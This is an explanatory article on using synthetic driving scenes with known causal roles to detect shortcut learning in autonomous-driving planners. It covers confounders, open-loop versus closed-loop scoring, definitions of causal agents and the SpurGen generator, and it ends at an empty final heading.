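# Synthetic driving benchmarks with known causal structure for testing shortcut learning in planners

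## What is a shortcut in a driving planner, and why do driving records hide it?

A synthetic driving benchmark with known causal structure is a set of simulated traffic scenes whose builders fixed or measured whether each object should affect how a car drives. Researchers use these scenes to test whether a planner, the part of a driving system that outputs the path and speed the vehicle should follow, has learned shortcuts. A shortcut is a learned rule that works on the training data through a correlation that does not hold in general. Recordings of real driving are plentiful, but they do not show which visible objects the driver was responding to.

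Many current planners are end-to-end, meaning they work from raw sensor data. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical task. The planner receives images from several cameras, the speed and recent motion of the ego vehicle (the vehicle it drives), and a command to go left, straight or right. It returns a series of positions for the next four seconds, which a controller turns into steering and acceleration.

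Developers usually train such a planner by imitation learning, most often in its simplest form, behavioural cloning. They record an expert, normally a human driver, and pair the sensor data from each moment with what the expert did next. Training adjusts the network until its output is close to the expert's. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) point out in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* that this procedure does not distinguish the causes of the expert's actions from things that merely correlate with them. Any input that helps predict the expert's action lowers the training error, whether or not the expert reacted to it.

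### The mailbox and the confounder

Suppose the logged drivers often slowed near a certain kind of mailbox. They slowed because people were stepping onto a crossing, and mailboxes in this town tend to stand beside crossings. A planner trained on the logs may learn to slow near mailboxes. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for examining finished planners, describes a similar case in which a planner slows near a building facade or roadside object because drivers in its logs often did, while ignoring the agent it should brake for.

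Guo and colleagues draw the situation as a graph with three variables. C is the scene context, such as road layout, weather and traffic density. S is what the planner perceives, and Y is the driving that follows. The arrows are C → S, C → Y and S → Y. Context affects what is in view, since crossings come with mailboxes, and what the driver does, since crossings come with pedestrians. A variable that influences two others is called a confounder. It creates a backdoor path, S ← C → Y, which makes S and Y correlated even where S has no effect on Y. The mailbox has no direct arrow to braking, and the two are correlated only through the crossing.

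Some invented counts show how far apart correlation and effect can lie. Take 1,000 logged moments:

| Place | Mailbox in view | Moments | Driver braked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near a crossing | yes | 160 | 128 | 80% |
| Near a crossing | no | 40 | 32 | 80% |
| Elsewhere | yes | 40 | 2 | 5% |
| Elsewhere | no | 760 | 38 | 5% |

The driver braked in 130 of the 200 moments with a mailbox in view, so P(brake | mailbox) is 65%. Without a mailbox, the probability is about 9%. A planner that braked at mailboxes would therefore predict these drivers fairly well. But within each kind of place, drivers brake equally often with or without a mailbox in view.

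The do-operator expresses the question that matters for driving. P(brake | do(mailbox)) is the probability that the driver brakes if someone puts a mailbox there, whatever the street is like. In the graph, the intervention deletes the arrows that lead into the mailbox, so the mailbox no longer carries any information about crossings. When the context is on record, the probability follows from a formula known as backdoor adjustment:

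P(Y | do(S)) = Σ_c P(Y | S, C = c) · P(C = c)

The sum weights the braking rate with a mailbox in each context by that context's share of all moments. Crossings make up 200 of the 1,000 moments, so the result is 0.80 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.20. The drivers also braked in 20% of all moments (200 of 1,000), so putting up a mailbox does not change the braking rate. The rate among moments with a mailbox was 65% because crossings account for four fifths of those moments but only one fifth of all moments.

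A planner that recognised every crossing and pedestrian perfectly would gain nothing from the mailbox in this table. But real perception is imperfect, and when a pedestrian is small, dark or half hidden behind a parked van while the mailbox is in plain view, using the mailbox lowers the training error. If every crossing had a mailbox and no other place had one, the second and third rows would be empty, and no calculation on the log could separate the two cues.

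The adjustment also requires a record of the context, which driving data mostly lacks. *CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tries to get around this during training. It clusters the internal features of an already trained planner, treats the clusters as stand-ins for the unknown contexts, and uses them to subtract the part of each signal that context alone would predict. It is uncertain how well the clusters match the real confounders, because they come from a network that learned from the same confounded data.

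Tang and colleagues give a second example. If other cars in the training data brake mostly at intersections, a planner that receives both the map and the other cars as inputs can learn to treat intersections as the reason to decelerate. They conclude that the ego vehicle may slow down at empty intersections and react sluggishly when a car ahead brakes somewhere else. The mailbox shortcut can cause the same two errors. Needless slowing is the visible one, but a planner that has come to depend on mailboxes may also brake late for a pedestrian at a crossing without one.

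### Why good test scores do not rule a shortcut out

Testing a network on held-out data, which it did not see in training, can reveal memorisation but not a shortcut that also works on that data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the positions changed, because it had learned the location and ignored the shape. No test on pictures with the original layout could have shown which of the two it was using. Held-out driving logs from the same town have the same problem, because the mailboxes still stand by the crossings and the drivers still brake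 there.

Researchers score planners on such logs by open-loop evaluation, which gives the planner a recorded moment and compares its plan with the recorded drive. The usual measures are the L2 error, which is the distance in metres between planned and recorded positions, and the collision rate, which is the share of plans that would overlap another road user. The plan never moves the vehicle, so the next test moment is still on the human driver's path. In closed-loop evaluation, the plan moves the vehicle, usually in a simulator, and the planner's next input comes from the vehicle's new position. The score is based on outcomes such as collisions and the share of the route completed.

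The difference matters because a planner that drives by itself changes its own inputs. De Haan and colleagues illustrate this with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A cloned planner can learn to brake only when the light is on. This fits recorded drives closely, but on the road the light stays off until the planner brakes, so the planner does not brake for a pedestrian. The ego vehicle's speed can feed back in a similar way. If a planner has learned that slow cars stay slow, one needless slowdown at a mailbox lowers its next speed input, which favours another slow plan. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, describe the resulting pattern as low open-loop loss with poor closed-loop performance.

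### The ego-status finding

In 2023 two groups showed that scores on the standard open-loop test depended little on the scene. The test used nuScenes, a dataset of about 1,000 scenes recorded mainly in Boston and Singapore. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) built AD-MLP, a small network with no camera or lidar input. It received 21 numbers: the ego vehicle's last four positions and headings, its velocity and acceleration, and the driving command. Its average L2 error was 0.29 m, compared with 0.37 m for VAD, a leading end-to-end planner that uses cameras. VAD had a lower collision rate, 0.14% against 0.19%, but the difference was two or three samples out of 4,819.

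One could suspect the command, because the test derived it from the recorded future: "left" meant that the driver had in fact moved more than two metres to the left within three seconds. But AD-MLP still reached 0.35 m without it. The past positions were another possible leak, since a human driver had produced them. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, removed those and kept only the command and the ego status, meaning the vehicle's current speed, acceleration and turning. The result hardly changed. They then took VAD and disturbed its inputs one at a time:

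| Planner and input | Average L2 error |
|---|---|
| VAD, cameras and ego status | 0.37 m |
| VAD, cameras without ego status | 1.25 m |
| Small network, ego status and command only | 0.35 m |
| Straight ahead at the current speed | 0.83 m |
| VAD, ego status and blank images | 0.46 m |
| VAD, cameras, input speed set to zero | 6.16 m |

With blank images, VAD detected no objects, yet its plans moved only 9 cm further from the human's on average. A false speed reading shifted them by metres. Blank images also raised the collision rate from 0.33% to 0.54%, so the cameras had some effect. Li and colleagues attribute the small change in average distance largely to the data, because 73.9% of nuScenes is driving straight ahead, where carrying on as before is nearly always right. The measures also missed important errors. When Li and colleagues counted plans that ran into the edge of the road,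 the network without cameras did worse than VAD and UniAD, another leading planner. Zhai and colleagues called their own model an "impractical toy".

Speed is a proper input for a planner, but the finding undermines the score. If a planner can lose sight of every object and still come within centimetres of its best result, we cannot tell from the score whether it brakes for pedestrians or for mailboxes. If a planner wrongly slows for a mailbox in one frame out of a hundred and ends up two metres behind the recorded car in that frame, its average error rises by only 2 cm. In frames where the recorded driver also slowed beside a mailbox, the shortcut lowers the error.

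### How later benchmarks responded

Benchmark designers changed both the scenes and the scoring. *NAVSIM* (2024) kept real recordings but dropped the scenes that a car could handle by holding its speed and heading. On the unfiltered data, that policy scored 79% and the human driver 91%; after filtering, they scored 22% and 95%. *NAVSIM* scores a four-second plan by simulating it on a map of the scene, rather than by measuring its distance from the human path. The score is zero if the car hits a road user or leaves the road, and otherwise it is an average of progress, safety margin and comfort.

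*Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested planners in closed loop on 220 short routes, covering 44 kinds of traffic situation in the CARLA simulator. AD-MLP completed none of the routes successfully. Its open-loop error was also high, at 3.64 m, because the driving was more varied. *DriveE2E* (2025), another closed-loop benchmark, also ranked AD-MLP last in both open and closed loop, and concluded that open-loop tests keep some value when the scenes are complex enough. Open-loop tests are less able to distinguish between good planners. In *Bench2Drive*, UniAD had a lower L2 error than VAD (0.73 m against 0.91 m) but a slightly worse driving score in closed loop.

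*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results and also supports this. L2 error had no significant rank correlation with the closed-loop driving score across seven planners (−0.36), while the *NAVSIM* score had a correlation of 0.90 across eight. These samples are very small, and a high correlation between rankings does not make an individual planner sound. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested only turns. Four planners produced successful plans for 86–95% of the turns in *NAVSIM* but passed only 9–68% of turns when they had to drive them in photorealistic simulators. Every recorded test moment in *NAVSIM* starts from where a human driver had put the car, so the planners never have to deal with the results of their own small heading errors. A planner can also score high on *NAVSIM* without paying much attention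 to current traffic. In *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026), a planner scored 91.1 with stored views of the location in place of live camera images, compared with 93.7 with the cameras.

Cao and colleagues narrowed the gap with a second version of the benchmark, which adds views rendered in advance from positions near the human driver's path. Across 83 planners, its scores explained 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores, compared with 70% for the best open-loop alternative.

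Even a full closed-loop test measures only how well a planner drives, not what it responds to. Among the eight planners that Wang and colleagues compared, SafeDrive had the best safety scores and ranked third overall in open loop, but came fifth in closed loop. They attribute the drop to penalties for driving too slowly. The score alone is not enough to tell whether SafeDrive was slow because of pedestrians, parked cars or mailboxes. A researcher can test whether the planner depends on a mailbox by deleting it from the input and checking whether the plan changes. But to call that dependence a mistake, the researcher also has to know that the driver would have braked without the mailbox, and the log only records what happened with the mailbox there.

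## What makes an agent causal or irrelevant?

An agent here means any object in the scene whose role is in question, such as a mailbox. It is causal if removing it would change how the ego vehicle ought to drive, or would have changed how an expert drove, and irrelevant otherwise. Relevance is different from reliance, which is how much a given planner's output changes when the agent is removed from its input. Two planners in the same scene can rely on the same mailbox to different degrees, but its relevance stays the same.

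The literature often conflates an object's relevance with a planner's reliance on it. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (Lusvarghi and Gozalvez, 2026) lists earlier definitions under which an object is relevant if failing to detect it could lead to a collision, if it affects a human driver's decisions, or if it makes a human driver stop or change lane. The paper instead defines relevance as an object's impact on the automated vehicle's driving, which is reliance. Under that definition, no reliance could count as spurious, because any object that affects the vehicle's driving is relevant, even a mailbox the planner has learned to brake for.

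With the questions apart, there are four possible cases:

| | Planner responds | Planner does not respond |
|---|---|---|
| Agent matters | Proper reliance: it brakes for a slower car ahead | Missed cause: it drives on towards a pedestrian half hidden by a van |
| Agent does not matter | Spurious reliance: it brakes for a mailbox | Properly ignored: it drives past a tree |

Neither reliance nor physical relevance can replace the other as a measurement. Guo and colleagues measured both in synthetic scenes, using a hand-written planner that brakes for mailboxes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the planner's average reliance was 0.84 on mailboxes, 0.76 on vehicles in or entering its path and 0.01 on trees. Ranking objects by reliance alone would therefore put mailboxes above those vehicles. The estimated physical relevance was 0.78 for the vehicles, 0.06 for mailboxes and 0.01 for trees, so relevance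 alone barely distinguishes mailboxes from trees.

### Removing an agent and measuring the difference

The most common definition of a causal agent uses removal. Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023), in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, define the effect of an agent i as the average distance between two trajectories of the ego agent:

E_i = (1/T) · Σ_t ‖ y_t − y_t(without i) ‖

Here y_t is the ego position at time step t in the full scene, y_t(without i) is the ego position at that step when agent i is absent, and T is the number of steps. The formula measures agent i's relevance if the trajectories come from an expert, and a planner's reliance on agent i if they are the planner's outputs.

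In an invented example, the ego vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s towards a crossing 22 m ahead. A pedestrian is stepping out there, next to a mailbox. The expert brakes and stops after 20 m, and a planner with a mailbox shortcut plans exactly the same stop. The table gives the distance travelled, in metres, with and without each agent:

| Driver and scene | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | Effect of removal |
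|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert and planner, full scene | 8.75 | 15 | 18.75 | 20 | |
| Expert, no pedestrian | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 9.4 m |
| Expert, no mailbox | 8.75 | 15 | 18.75 | 20 | 0 m |
| Planner, no pedestrian | 9 | 16 | 21 | 24 | 1.9 m |
| Planner, no mailbox | 9.5 | 18 | 25.5 | 32 | 5.6 m |

Removing the pedestrian shifts the expert's position by 1.25, 5, 11.25 and 20 m at the four steps, an average of 9.4 m. The planner has zero open-loop error in the full scene, yet it relies three times as much on the mailbox as on the pedestrian. At a crossing without a mailbox, it would drive through the pedestrian's path within three seconds.

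A designer needs a threshold to turn these distances into labels. Rahimi and colleagues call an agent non-causal if its effect is below 0.02 and causal if it is above 0.1, and they leave agents in between unlabelled. Such small values make sense because their simulator has no randomness. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo, 2026) sets the threshold at 0 m, so any effect on the plans of Autoware, an open-source driving system, counts.

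Trained planners are noisier. PlanT 2.0, which receives a list of objects instead of camera images, can change its plan when the same objects arrive in a different order. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez measured this noise and set their thresholds at its 99th percentile, 2.0 m/s for the planned speed and 1.5 m for the planned path. An object counts as causal if its effect exceeds either threshold, since a planner may respond to a slow car by braking in its lane, which changes the speed, or by overtaking at full speed, which changes the path. These thresholds miss smaller effects, such as a mailbox that lowers the planned speed by 1.5 m/s.

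*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) uses a different measure for models that explain their driving in words. The researchers erase from the images the object that the model gave as its reason, run the model again, and divide the shift in its trajectory by the shift that blank cameras cause. Dividing by the blank-camera shift adapts the scale to each model, but the ratio means little for a model that barely uses its cameras.

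Reading reliance from a planner's attention weights, which set how strongly each input feeds into the output, would take less computation than removing objects. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez compared the two methods in more than 80,000 synthetic scenes. On straight single-lane roads with one object that affected the plan, the best attention method found that object 98.3% of the time. In more complex layouts with two such objects, it found fewer than half of them. It also raised many false alarms. With a stricter cut-off, when it picked out a single object on a straight single-lane road, removing that object changed the plan in only 27.9% of cases. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suggest that PlanT's attention tends to settle on the car in front because the planner learned from an expert that sets its speed by that car, whether or not the car is slow enough to matter.

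The effect of removing an object also depends on when it disappears. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026), a set of test questions about recorded street scenes, gives the example of a green light that the ego vehicle has just passed. Deleting the light now changes nothing, but if it had been missing for the past two seconds, the vehicle might not have entered the junction. The benchmark labels such a light a "triggering" cause, as opposed to a "sustaining" cause such as a car that the ego vehicle is still following. It also holds the route fixed, because a car on the left may not matter to a driver going straight on but does matter to one moving into the left lane.

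### Agents that act through others or together

Sometimes an agent affects the ego vehicle only by changing another agent's behavior. Rahimi and colleagues, who simulated crowds of pedestrians, give an example in which an elderly walker makes a second walker change course, and the ego agent slows down for the second walker. Removing the elderly walker changes the ego agent's path only if the simulation lets the second walker respond by going straight. If the simulation replays the second walker's recorded detour instead, the measured effect is zero.

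The designer therefore has to decide which agents may react to a change. Chembu and colleagues pass a change along known dependencies and hold everything else fixed. For example, if a red light turns green, the car waiting at it sets off, while a car in the next lane that is responding to an unseen signal behaves as before.

Rahimi and colleagues class a causal agent as direct if it was visible to the ego agent at any time step, and as indirect if it never was. The distinction depends on visibility, not on how the agent affects the ego agent. A causal agent such as an elderly walker in plain view would count as direct even if the ego agent slowed only for another person.

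Indirect causes also complicate the comparison with reliance. When a researcher deletes an object from a planner's input, the other objects stay where they are, so the test leaves out any effect that runs through them. Once the second walker starts to change course, a planner can drive well by watching that walker alone. Before then, the elderly walker may be the only warning. A benchmark that requires the planner to respond to every indirect cause will record missed causes even when the planner made no mistake.

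Removing agents one at a time has a different problem when either of two agents alone would make the ego vehicle wait. Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo describe a vehicle waiting to turn left at a T-junction while two cars approach. If one car is removed, the vehicle still gives way to the other, so single removals would make both cars seem irrelevant. Lusvarghi et al. propose starting from an empty road and adding one object at a time, which shows that each car makes the vehicle stop.

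Adding objects also misses some cases, such as a scene from Lusvarghi and Gozalvez in which two slow cars occupy both lanes ahead and force the ego vehicle to slow down. The table compares this road with the blocked junction. Car A on the two-lane road is the one in the ego vehicle's lane.

| Cars present | Blocked junction | Two-lane road |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | waits | slows down |
| Only A | waits | changes lane |
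| Only B | waits | drives on |
| Neither | drives on | drives on |

Removal compares the top row with the two middle rows, and identifies both causes on the two-lane road but neither in the junction. Addition compares the bottom row with the middle rows, and identifies both causes in the junction but misses car B on the two-lane road, because B has an effect only when it blocks the way around A.

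*A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus* (2025) notes that counterfactual definitions of causation struggle with preemption, where one event produces an effect before another can. On the road, a car that stops in front of the ego vehicle, just short of an occupied crossing, may preempt the pedestrian as the cause of the ego vehicle's stop. Without the car, the ego vehicle would still have stopped for the pedestrian, a few metres further on.

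Chembu and colleagues use rules to label scenes with more than one sufficient cause. When two objects independently constrain the ego vehicle, they keep both as causes, although their removal formula would drop both. But when the ego vehicle is waiting at a red light and a car crosses in front of it, they treat the light as the cause and the car as shielded by it. That car might also have held the vehicle back if there had been no light, so it can be hard to tell which rule applies. Unless a benchmark's designer specifies which of two sufficient causes gets the label, annotators will decide scene by scene.

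Reliance tests that remove agents one at a time can also miss agents that a planner responds to. If a planner correctly brakes for either of two cars in a junction, removing just one doesn't change its behavior, because it still brakes for the other. These tests can miss shortcuts for the same reason. If a planner would brake for a mailbox but is already stopping for a car ahead, removing the mailbox has no effect, so test scenes for a mailbox shortcut should include some with no other reason to brake.

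The problem grows with the number of agents. An ego vehicle might keep half a metre to the left of its usual line because of six parked cars. Removing any one of them leaves a gap too short to swing into, so the path stays the same, but if all six are gone, the vehicle returns to the middle of its lane. Rahimi and colleagues found this joint effect in their crowds, where the ego agent often changed its path when they removed more than two neighbours that had each counted as non-causal.

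Rahimi and colleagues removed agents only one at a time because 12 neighbours allow 12 single removals but 4,095 possible groups. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, would average an agent's effect over every order in which the agents could be removed. In the blocked junction, the first car removed has no effect and the second has the full effect, so averaging over both orders would give each car half. This treats the two cars fairly, but calculating it exactly requires a run for every group. A designer who only wants to delete all irrelevant agents at once can check the deletion with one extra run of the expert with the whole group removed. Guo and colleagues also test objects one at a time, and they leave to future work a test for shortcuts in which a planner relies slightly on each of many objects.

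### A pedestrian who has not stepped out

A pedestrian standing at the kerb may have no effect on the driving now and a large effect a second later. Chembu and colleagues therefore use three categories. In slightly simplified notation, with S for the ego vehicle's speed, acceleration and change of heading:

active(X) ⇔ S(scene) ≠ S(scene without X)

dormant(X) ⇔ X is not active, but would be active in some state that it can reach within 0.5 s

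distractor(X) ⇔ X is neither active nor dormant

For the active test, X is missing throughout the two seconds before the moment in question. In one example, the ego vehicle approaches a junction with a green light (active), a pedestrian beside the crossing (dormant) and a car parked on the right shoulder (distractor).

Almost anything might become relevant in half a second if every physical possibility counted, so the dormant category covers only changes that come from the agent's own action. This rules out a burst tyre or cargo falling off a truck. The agent must also show some intent towards the ego vehicle's path, have no barrier in the way, and be near the lane or heading towards it. A pedestrian at the kerb who faces the road and is moving forward qualifies. Someone standing near the crossing but facing away does not, nor does someone walking along the pavement parallel to the road.

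These limits make the category workable, but half a second is short. A car at 50 km/h needs more than two seconds to stop, even braking hard at 6 m/s². A child who could be on the road in one second counts as a distractor under the definition, although a careful driver would already be slowing down. If the driver does slow down, removing the child changes the driving, which makes the child active. Whether a pedestrian is dormant therefore depends partly on how cautious the reference driver is.

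If the only labels were "causal" and "irrelevant", a designer would have to label the waiting pedestrian irrelevant, and the benchmark would then penalise planners for sensible caution. One solution is to leave doubtful objects out of the score. Guo and colleagues do this in one of their tests by deleting only static objects well clear of the lane, so a planner is not penalised for responding to an object that could matter.

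### Can the object reach the path in time?

Under the geometric definition, an object's relevance depends on where it is, how it moves and whether it could get in the ego vehicle's way, so there is no need to re-run the scene. *Safe Perception* (2022) gives a simple version: an object is not safety-relevant if a collision with it is impossible in the near future, and only the closest object in each lane can affect the vehicle directly. *Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories* (2023) describes both this reachability approach and an alternative, which is to disturb a particular planner's input and observe the effect.

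Guo and colleagues turn the geometric idea into a score between 0 and 1:

ρ = c · max(π, τ) · ω

The factor c is the detector's confidence that the object is there. π measures how far the object, or its predicted movement, overlaps the strip of road the ego vehicle will use. τ is an urgency term, 1 − TTC/T_max, limited to the range 0 to 1, where TTC is the time to collision. If T_max is 5 s, a cyclist two seconds from a collision has an urgency of 0.6. ω is a weight for the class of object, which can be higher for pedestrians and cyclists. A mailbox behind the kerb does not overlap the strip and is not on a collision course, so its score is zero.

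Such a score has the advantage of not depending on driving logs or on an expert whose reactions might be faulty. Even if mailboxes stand beside every crossing in the training data, the geometry still shows that they cannot enter the road.

Storms, Mori and Peters (2023), in *SURE-Val*, reported that geometric and planner-based definitions led to different conclusions and that nobody had reconciled them. To check their own geometric rule, which marked about 10% of nearby objects in nuScenes recordings as irrelevant, they deleted those objects from the input of a trained motion predictor, which stood in for a human driver, and tested whether the distribution of its errors changed. As a control, they deleted vehicles within 2 m of the line straight ahead of the car, which are plainly relevant. The test detected the control deletion, although it covered only 5% of objects, and they report that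 their rule passed. But the predictor's output varied by 0.33 m on average between runs on identical input, which could mask small effects. A trained predictor may also have learned shortcuts or missed causes, so the test measures what the predictor relies on, which is not necessarily what matters to human drivers.

The definitions also give different answers for a car that approaches from a side road and then gives way. It is relevant by geometry because it could reach the ego path, but Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo measured an effect of 0 m for such a car, compared with 6.1 m for one that pulled out across the ego vehicle's path. They say that human annotators wrongly labelled the waiting car as relevant in one data set. The label is defensible, because Autoware received each car's true future path from the simulator, including the fact that the car would stop, and a driver without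 that information has good reason to be ready to brake. The designer has to choose whether to judge relevance with hindsight or by what a driver could have known at the time.

Stop signs and traffic lights cause the opposite disagreement, because the geometric rule scores them as irrelevant even though a planner should respond to them. A stop sign stands still beside the road, so it has no overlap with the path (π = 0) and is on no collision course (τ = 0). A high class weight does not raise ρ, because it multiplies zero. Guo and colleagues flag objects with high reliance and low ρ, so their method would flag a stop sign that a planner correctly stops for, just as it would flag a mailbox that a planner brakes for. Their results are unaffected because they audited vehicles, pedestrians and roadside objects, not signs or signals. But a benchmark that applied the geometric rule to everything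 in view would label proper reliance on signs and signals as spurious.

Removing a stop sign can correctly identify it as causal, but only if the expert responds to the visible sign. A scripted expert in a simulator may take its stop lines from the map, so deleting the sign would leave its path unchanged. It is unclear what removing a traffic light means, since a junction without one has its own rules of priority. Switching the light from red to green is a better-defined test.

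Chembu and colleagues put signals, signs, stop lines and crossings in a separate category for things that impose a traffic rule but cannot act, and they never class them as distractors. A stop sign therefore never counts as irrelevant, so their distractor questions cannot test whether a model stops for a sign that faces the side street. To test for that shortcut, a designer has to record which lane each sign or signal governs and treat it as irrelevant to traffic in other lanes.

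## How is a scene generated with every agent's role fixed in advance?

The designer of a synthetic scene first chooses each agent's role, such as one agent that the ego vehicle must brake for and four that it can ignore, and then picks positions and speeds to match. The chosen roles serve as ground-truth labels, so the scene needs no annotator. For a street recording, someone has to work out afterwards which objects mattered to the driver. Chembu and colleagues use a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, to infer each object's role from camera images and two seconds of position and speed data. But if the positions and speeds in a synthetic scene do not fit an agent's intended role, its label is wrong, and without annotators nobody may notice.

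### Three cars and three equations

In *Evaluating Temporal Observation-Based Causal Discovery Techniques Applied to Road Driver Behaviour*, Howard and Kunze (2023) built a traffic scene with about the simplest causal structure possible. One car follows a lead car, and a third car drives independently of both. They used the scene to test causal discovery methods, which infer which car influences which from a record of the cars' speeds or accelerations. The correct result is always a single causal link, from the lead car to the follower.

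The simulation gives the lead car and the independent car a series of target speeds. A controller sets each car's acceleration in proportion to how far it is from its target. The follower has no target speed. It tries to stay 2.24 seconds behind the lead car, and it reacts half a second late, as a human driver might. In slightly simplified form, with v for speed, a for acceleration and k for a constant that Howard and Kunze set to 1:

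a_lead(t) = k · (target_lead(t) − v_lead(t))

a_independent(t) = k · (target_independent(t) − v_independent(t))

a_follower(t) = k · (gap(t − 0.5 s) − desired gap(t − 0.5 s))

The right-hand sides of the equations contain the whole causal graph. The gap depends on the lead car's position, so an arrow runs from the lead car to the follower. The lead car's equation includes nothing about the follower. The independent car appears only in its own equation, so it affects neither of the others. At 20 m/s, the desired gap is about 45 m. If the lead car brakes and the gap falls 3 m short of that, the follower brakes at 3 m/s² half a second later.

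Howard and Kunze also justify the arrow without reference to the code. Braking by the lead car is enough to make the follower brake, since the two would otherwise collide. When the follower speeds up, the lead car must have done so as well, because the follower could not safely go faster than the car in front. If we treat the follower as the ego vehicle, the lead car is a causal agent and the independent car is irrelevant. A designer who wants to re-run the scene without the lead car has to add a rule for driving on an open road, because the third equation has no value when there is no gap.

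Each scene lasts 50 to 70 seconds, during which the lead car and the independent car each change speed 12 times. The simulation keeps acceleration between −6.56 and 3.5 m/s² and adds random noise to what the cars sense and how they respond. Howard and Kunze scored ten methods on 200 such scenes using F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of reported arrows that are correct) and recall (the share of true arrows found). The best methods scored close to the maximum of 1.0, but on real recordings of the same situation the best score was about 0.565.

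They suggest three reasons for the gap: real data is noisier, human reaction times vary, and the real scenes contain a few interactions at most, compared with 12 in the synthetic ones. A designer can adjust the last two in the generator. Drawing a new reaction time for every speed change and allowing only one or two changes per scene would make the synthetic task harder without making the answer less certain.

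*CausalCity* by McDuff, Song and colleagues (2021) had already used leader-follower pairs in a simulated city with 4, 8 or 12 cars. It has two versions, each with 5,000 scenarios. The two cars in a pair receive the same list of driving actions, and one starts ahead of the other. In the simple version, all cars move at a constant speed. In the rendered version, they brake for each other and stop at traffic lights, which act as confounders. Causal discovery was generally less accurate in the rendered version.

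The labels in *CausalCity* are open to objection because a follower with its own copy of the action list would drive the same route without the leader. Removing the leader from the simple version should therefore change nothing. The shared list is a common cause of both cars' movements, much as the crossing explains both the mailbox and the braking. In the rendered version, a leader can make its follower brake, but so can any other car in front. Howard and Kunze avoided this problem by making the follower's acceleration depend on the lead car's position.

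### SpurGen: street scenes from a recipe

Guo and colleagues wrote a scene generator called SpurGen to test audit methods, which are procedures that examine a finished planner and flag the agents on which it spuriously relies. SpurGen has no images. A scene is a short list of objects, each with a position, a velocity, a class and a confidence value of the kind that an object detector would report. The program produces 400 scenes by the following recipe:

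1. Choose the environment, which is sunny in 134 scenes, rainy in 133 and night in 133. It affects the detector's confidence and the amount of clutter beside the road.
2. Add the agents that matter. These are vehicles or pedestrians in the ego vehicle's path that it is closing in on, and vehicles that cut in from the side.
3. Add one to five trees away from the path.
4. In 40% of scenes, add a billboard away from the path.
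5. In half of the scenes, add a mailbox, usually away from the path but occasionally near the edge of the lane.

The result is 1,781 objects:

| Category | Objects | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle in the path or cutting in | 402 | causal |
| Pedestrian | 153 | causal |
| Tree | 851 | irrelevant |
| Mailbox | 204 | irrelevant |
| Billboard | 171 | irrelevant |

These counts do not quite fit the written description, which lists both an in-path agent and a cut-in vehicle for each scene. The 400 scenes would then need at least 800 causal agents, but there are only 555. If every scene has an in-path agent, at most 155 scenes can also have a cut-in vehicle.

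Trees, mailboxes and billboards are all irrelevant, but they serve different purposes. SpurGen's hand-written planner ignores trees, brakes for mailboxes, and brakes for billboards in sunny scenes but not in rain or at night. An audit method should therefore flag mailboxes and billboards in sunny scenes, but not trees. Guo and colleagues count only 255 instances of spurious reliance among the 375 mailboxes and billboards, partly because the planner ignores some of the billboards.

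The table below shows an example scene with invented numbers and a mix of objects that follows the recipe. The ego vehicle drives at 12 m/s in sunny weather. Its lane extends 2 m to either side of the centre line, the width Guo and colleagues used when they applied their method to real recordings.

| Object | Distance ahead | Distance from lane centre | Speed along the road | Speed towards the lane | Role |
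|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow car | 40 m | 0 m | 6 m/s | 0 | causal |
| Car cutting in | 15 m | 3.5 m, left | 8 m/s | 1 m/s | causal |
| Tree | 12 m | 7 m, right | 0 | 0 | irrelevant |
| Tree | 30 m | 8 m, left | 0 | 0 | irrelevant |
| Billboard | 45 m | 10 m, right | 0 | 0 | irrelevant |
| Mailbox | 20 m | 2.4 m, right | 0 | 0 | irrelevant |

Trees and billboards are easy to classify because they are far from the lane and do not move. The cut-in car and the mailbox are harder. The car is currently further from the lane than the mailbox, so a method that uses only current positions would rank them in the wrong order. But the car is moving sideways and will enter the lane after 1.5 seconds. If neither vehicle changes speed, the ego vehicle will hit it after 3.75 seconds. A distant, slow cut-in is even harder to classify because its sideways speed is small and it will not matter for some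 time.

Noise makes these cases worse. Guo and colleagues generate versions of the scenes by adding random errors, with standard deviations of up to 1.5, to the positions, velocities and confidence values. If the position errors had a standard deviation of 1 m, the mailbox in the table would appear to be inside the lane about a third of the time. Its role would stay the same, because the generator assigned that role based on the true position. An audit method that uses only the objects' apparent positions would sometimes misclassify the mailbox as an obstacle.

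Assigning roles by category may mislabel the slow car in the table. Once the other car has cut in, the ego vehicle has to slow to that car's 8 m/s, and the slow car is still about 20 m further on. Deleting the slow car might therefore leave the ego vehicle's plan for the next four seconds unchanged, even though the recipe treats every closing vehicle in the path as causal. An agent's category shows only that agents of that kind can matter, so a scene with two agents labeled causal needs a check that each one makes a difference there.

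### Acting out a scripted risk

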